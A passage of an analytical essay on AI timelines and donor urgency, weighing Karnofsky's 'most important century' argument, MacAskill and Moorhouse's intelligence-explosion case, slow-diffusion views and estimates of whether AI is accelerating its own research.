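He weighs it against the number of centuries there will be. If the future is about as long as humanity's past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, depending on who counts as human. If civilization lasts for billions of years, any given century has a prior chance of 1 in 10 million or less of being the pivotal one.

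Karnofsky raises this starting probability mainly by pointing out how early people today live and how far humanity has come in the 10,000 years since civilization began. Someone might reasonably see a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization in the next 100 centuries. Each of those centuries then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He says this is still about 100 times too low for his conclusion. The remaining evidence has to multiply the odds by between 180 and 430.

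He turns to growth only after this, and he puts no number on what it adds. By his own figures, it seems to add very little. Today's growth can't last more than about 80 further centuries. If the 10% chance falls within those 80 centuries instead of the next 100, each century's chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Even someone certain that the launch will come while growth is fast could give each century only a 1 in 80 chance, and would need further evidence worth a factor of between 14 and 34.

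A critic of the series complains that Karnofsky never turns such facts into an argument that a century of fast growth is more likely than others to produce transformative AI. Instead, the critic says, Karnofsky lists things that make the period special, which makes readers more willing to believe one more special thing about it. The complaint is fair about growth. Being open to surprises doesn't help either, because surprises can delay AI as well as hasten it. If you think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2130, it has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100. If you then decide that you know less than you thought and extend the range to 2530, the chance falls to 14%.

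The critic also finds no test in the series for whether one century is more important than another. Without one, it is easy to treat the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century as proof that this is the most important century. If AI is as momentous as the Industrial Revolution, but four more upheavals of that size follow before civilization takes a lasting form, this century has only about a one in five chance of containing the most important of them. Karnofsky does separate the arrival of AI from its consequences when he multiplies his probabilities, but his probabilities for the consequences are largely guesses.

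The growth argument is more useful in Karnofsky's reply to people who expect the last two centuries of steady growth to continue. Transformative AI might raise annual growth to 100% or more, and if a change that large were close, we would expect growth to be speeding up already. Karnofsky concedes that growth wasn't speeding up when he wrote, and says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. But he points again to the longer history of acceleration, and to Roodman's curve, which projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman advised people to read that projection loosely, as only making an upswing more plausible.

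Anyone who accepts this reply can no longer object that the world never changes so fast. But the reply gives no reason to think that the next change will come soon or that AI will cause it.

A little information about AI moves the starting point much further. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy report that forecasts artificial general intelligence using only how long people have been trying to build it, how much they have invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded, with no information about what AI systems can do. If the attempt began in 1956, the coming decades will account for a large share of the total effort. The report puts the chance of success at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. If we apply Karnofsky's guesses about the consequences to the 20% figure, this century has a 10% chance of fitting his modest claim and a 5% chance of fitting his ambitious one, compared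 with 0.1% before we considered AI.

### Telling one decade from another

If growth stays at 2%, the growth rate gives no reason to think one century is more pivotal than another, or for a donor to act in one decade rather than another.

Suppose fast growth will last another 200 years, and one of those 20 decades will be decisive. Without other evidence, the coming decade has a 5% chance of being the decisive one. If AI is now improving in a way that is ten times as likely just before the decisive decade as at any other time, that chance rises to about 34%. Evidence that would look the same in every decade could not raise it.

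MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) try to provide such evidence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to take over the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from the supply of research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that AI companies could run about 25 times as many copies of a model of given ability each year as the year before, because each copy needed a tenth as much computing power and the companies had two and a half times as much available. While AI does only a little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the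 total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

Making progress ten times faster takes far more than ten times as much research effort, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work and discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, progress speeds up tenfold only if research effort immediately rises 21.5-fold. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. By the end of the decade, research effort must be about 620 times what it was before the initial rise.

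In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected increase is still about a thousand times larger.

The margin is large, but some experiments, such as drug trials, take years however much thought goes into them. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere, since their argument needs only a century's worth of progress on average. But the world would face fewer urgent decisions if mathematics advanced by a century and medicine, energy and weapons by a decade than if they all advanced by a century.

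This is a marked change of emphasis for MacAskill. In his chapter on the hinge of history, he thought fast growth might continue for centuries and treated waiting as the better default. He and Moorhouse now describe a period that could begin and end within one person's career, and they want people to start preparing for it immediately.

The two positions are compatible because they address different questions. The chapter is about whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill and Moorhouse are looking for what they call grand challenges. A development counts as one if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between immediate, painless extinction and the best civilization people could achieve. A decision can pass this test without being among the most important in a billion years, and it can pass even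 by the standards of someone who cares only about the next few decades.

### Decisions that cannot wait

To show how speed would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the first atomic bomb three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People wouldn't speed up along with technology, so they would have about a tenth of the time to make the same decisions.

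One could reply that AI will help with these decisions, so the only urgent task is to make sure it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending years searching by hand for drugs that an AI system may soon find much faster.

Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A politician or the head of a company might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable systems that came later. The chance to deal with a later problem can also pass early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected them to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last significant one on space had lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any changes. Politicians and company heads usually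 stay in their posts for years, so whoever holds power when rapid change begins may still hold it when it ends.

A final kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win the race to build superintelligent AI. Suppose two countries are competing, and one has a 20% chance of getting there first. It would probably prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it, since a fifth would already make its people rich and secure. Its rival may likewise prefer a guaranteed 80% to an 80% chance of everything. Once one country has won, it gains nothing by sharing, so a fund that waits to see who wins can't bring about this agreement, however much it spends.

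MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible, because the winner might break its word. Even so, the example gives a better reason for urgency than growth does, because it shows what people can do now and which event would end their chance to do it.

### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, which is slower, and from adoption by people and organisations, which is slower still. A company may train a better model in months, but a hospital then has to find out whether the model is safe, change how its staff work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines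 with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electricity.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to learn from accidents and improve the rules, as they did with cars. Preparing for one chaotic decade would then be less useful than making institutions resilient to many kinds of trouble. There might also be no short period in which a donor's money does far more good than at other times.

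Experience outside the AI industry gives this view some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

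But slow adoption is less of an obstacle for the companies that develop AI. They can use a new model for their own programming as soon as it works, without first persuading a cautious customer. AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it changes hospitals or factories. The disagreement is then about whether this research would produce systems that spread more easily, for instance by learning a hospital's routines without years of help from specialists.

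Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely, in the near term, to accelerate in a narrow range of skills than in all the skills the economy needs. Tasks such as programming and mathematics are easy to check, so AI can improve at them through rapid trial and error. Judging a patient's care or a government's policy takes much longer. A company could make extraordinary progress on easily checked tasks while most businesses noticed little difference.

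### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Better AI can help researchers find more efficient ways to train AI, and more efficient training produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the loop has to be strong enough to overcome that. In their model it is strong enough if:

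return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better methods on AI > 1

Each term compares percentage changes. The return to research, for example, is how fast training methods improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of training methods and research effort both triple each year, which makes this term about 1. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and on that scale the last term is about 6.5. The effect of AI on research must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that AI that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point.

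Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since it launched its coding tool in February 2025, so the productivity gain works out to about 9% a point, which is less than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

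The conclusion is sensitive to both inputs. One of the listed estimates has training methods improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research roughly doubles and the required gain falls to about 7% a point.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Enough if methods improve threefold a year? | Enough if methods improve tenfold a year? |
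|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | No | No |
| 2-fold | 4% | No | No |
| 4-fold | 9% | No | Yes |

The first two rows use the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. All three figures are people's estimates of their own productivity, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study in which AI made software engineers slower.

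Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose training an AI system involves two jobs that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that job free would halve the total cost and produce a burst of progress, but progress would then stall until AI could help with the other job.

Other signs can be measured but are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that each engineer at Anthropic added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can take on more of the research without starting a sustained process of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement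 for gains that continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next, and a couple of productive years can't establish that gains continue in this way.

But failing this test wouldn't make AI progress slow. *From Grind to Grasp* also explains how progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, because more people or machines work on the problem at once and can use each other's findings. AI companies have been tripling their research effort every year. While that continues, AI may improve very quickly even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. It may not continue for long, since power and money are limited and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

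Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. The superforecasters in the table below are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into AI, adjusted for improvements in methods.

| Forecast | Year made | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence by 2100, judging only from past effort (Open Philanthropy) | 2021 | 20% |
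| Transformative AI by 2100 (Karnofsky) | 2021 | About 67% |
| An intelligence explosion this century (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2025 | Over 50% |
| Effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 (superforecasters) | 2025 | 8% |
| The same event (experts) | 2025 | 20% |
| AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 (Jack Clark) | 2026 | 60% |

Clark co-founded Anthropic. He sees more of the newest research than most forecasters do, but he has a financial interest in people believing that AI is powerful.

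Even the lowest figure is high compared with any probability the growth argument can support. Suppose a tripling in the growth of effective compute had only a one in ten chance of leading to decisions with lasting effects. The superforecasters' 8% would then imply a 0.8% chance of such decisions by 2029. MacAskill's 10%, spread evenly over 10,000 years, gives a four-year period a 0.004% chance of containing the most influential time. The two events aren't the same, but the first estimate is 200 times the second, so it could be much too high for this comparison and still be the larger of the two.

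### Slowing AI down

If rapid change leaves people too little time to decide well, they could try to slow it down. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that his brother's government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a long lead in AI could slow down at the most dangerous stage. Governments could also require companies to test their systems before releasing them. If only one country did so, its rivals might overtake it, so such rules would probably need international agreement.

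Their least obvious suggestion is to speed up some AI research now. If people find the easier improvements in training methods before AI can do the research itself, AI will have fewer left to find all at once, and change will be slower at its peak. But the explosion would also start sooner. Someone setting up an institution that takes ten years to build might be hurt more by the earlier start than helped by the slower peak.

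A slowdown is useful only if people use the extra time. Suppose inspectors need five years to develop a reliable way to check that countries are obeying an AI treaty, but the treaty will be needed in three. A two-year delay would give them enough time, while a one-year delay would be too short and a longer one would add nothing to this project. Existing dangers, such as nuclear stockpiles, also continue during each extra year. A general slowdown is therefore harder to justify than one timed so that a specific safeguard is ready when it is needed.

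In this example, the two-year delay greatly increases the influence of a donor who funds the inspectors, because the inspectors' work would otherwise come too late. In other cases, a slowdown would reduce donors' influence because governments and companies would have time to pay for the necessary safeguards themselves.

Losing influence would be no reason to oppose the slowdown. A firefighter can save more people in a city with many fires, but nobody should start fires to make her more influential. Influence helps a donor decide where to give, but it doesn't measure how well things are going. People who care about the long-term future should gladly give up some influence if that makes the future safer.

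### Acting without the growth argument

Finding that growth has no connection with influence could greatly weaken any case for urgency about AI that rests on this being the most important century. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 raises a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 9%, but a 1 in 10 million chance to only 0.001%. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 because of growth would have to move back towards 1 in 10 million, unless she could justify the higher figure in another way, such as by how early people today are in history.

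Most work on AI doesn't depend on such a strong claim. To decide whether to prepare for rapid change, a donor needs to estimate how likely it is and what preparation would achieve. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm in an intelligence explosion, it is worth funding as long as the chance of an intelligence explosion is above 0.1%. This is true whether the future lasts a century or a billion years.

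MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before the fire. They argue that much of this preparation would cost little even if the explosion never came. Companies can agree in advance to introduce certain safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous ability, and until then they pay for little more than the tests. Governments can give officials who do sensitive work access to the best AI models and train them to use the models well. Stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases would also be valuable in an ordinary pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object to most of this, since it makes institutions more resilient whether AI spreads in five years or fifty.

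Other proposals have larger downsides and need stronger evidence. A long, worldwide pause in AI development might delay new medicines that people need now, and rivals would have strong reasons to cheat. Giving away an entire fortune in the next two years leaves nothing for later opportunities. The case for either has to rest on what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and which safeguards will be ready in time.
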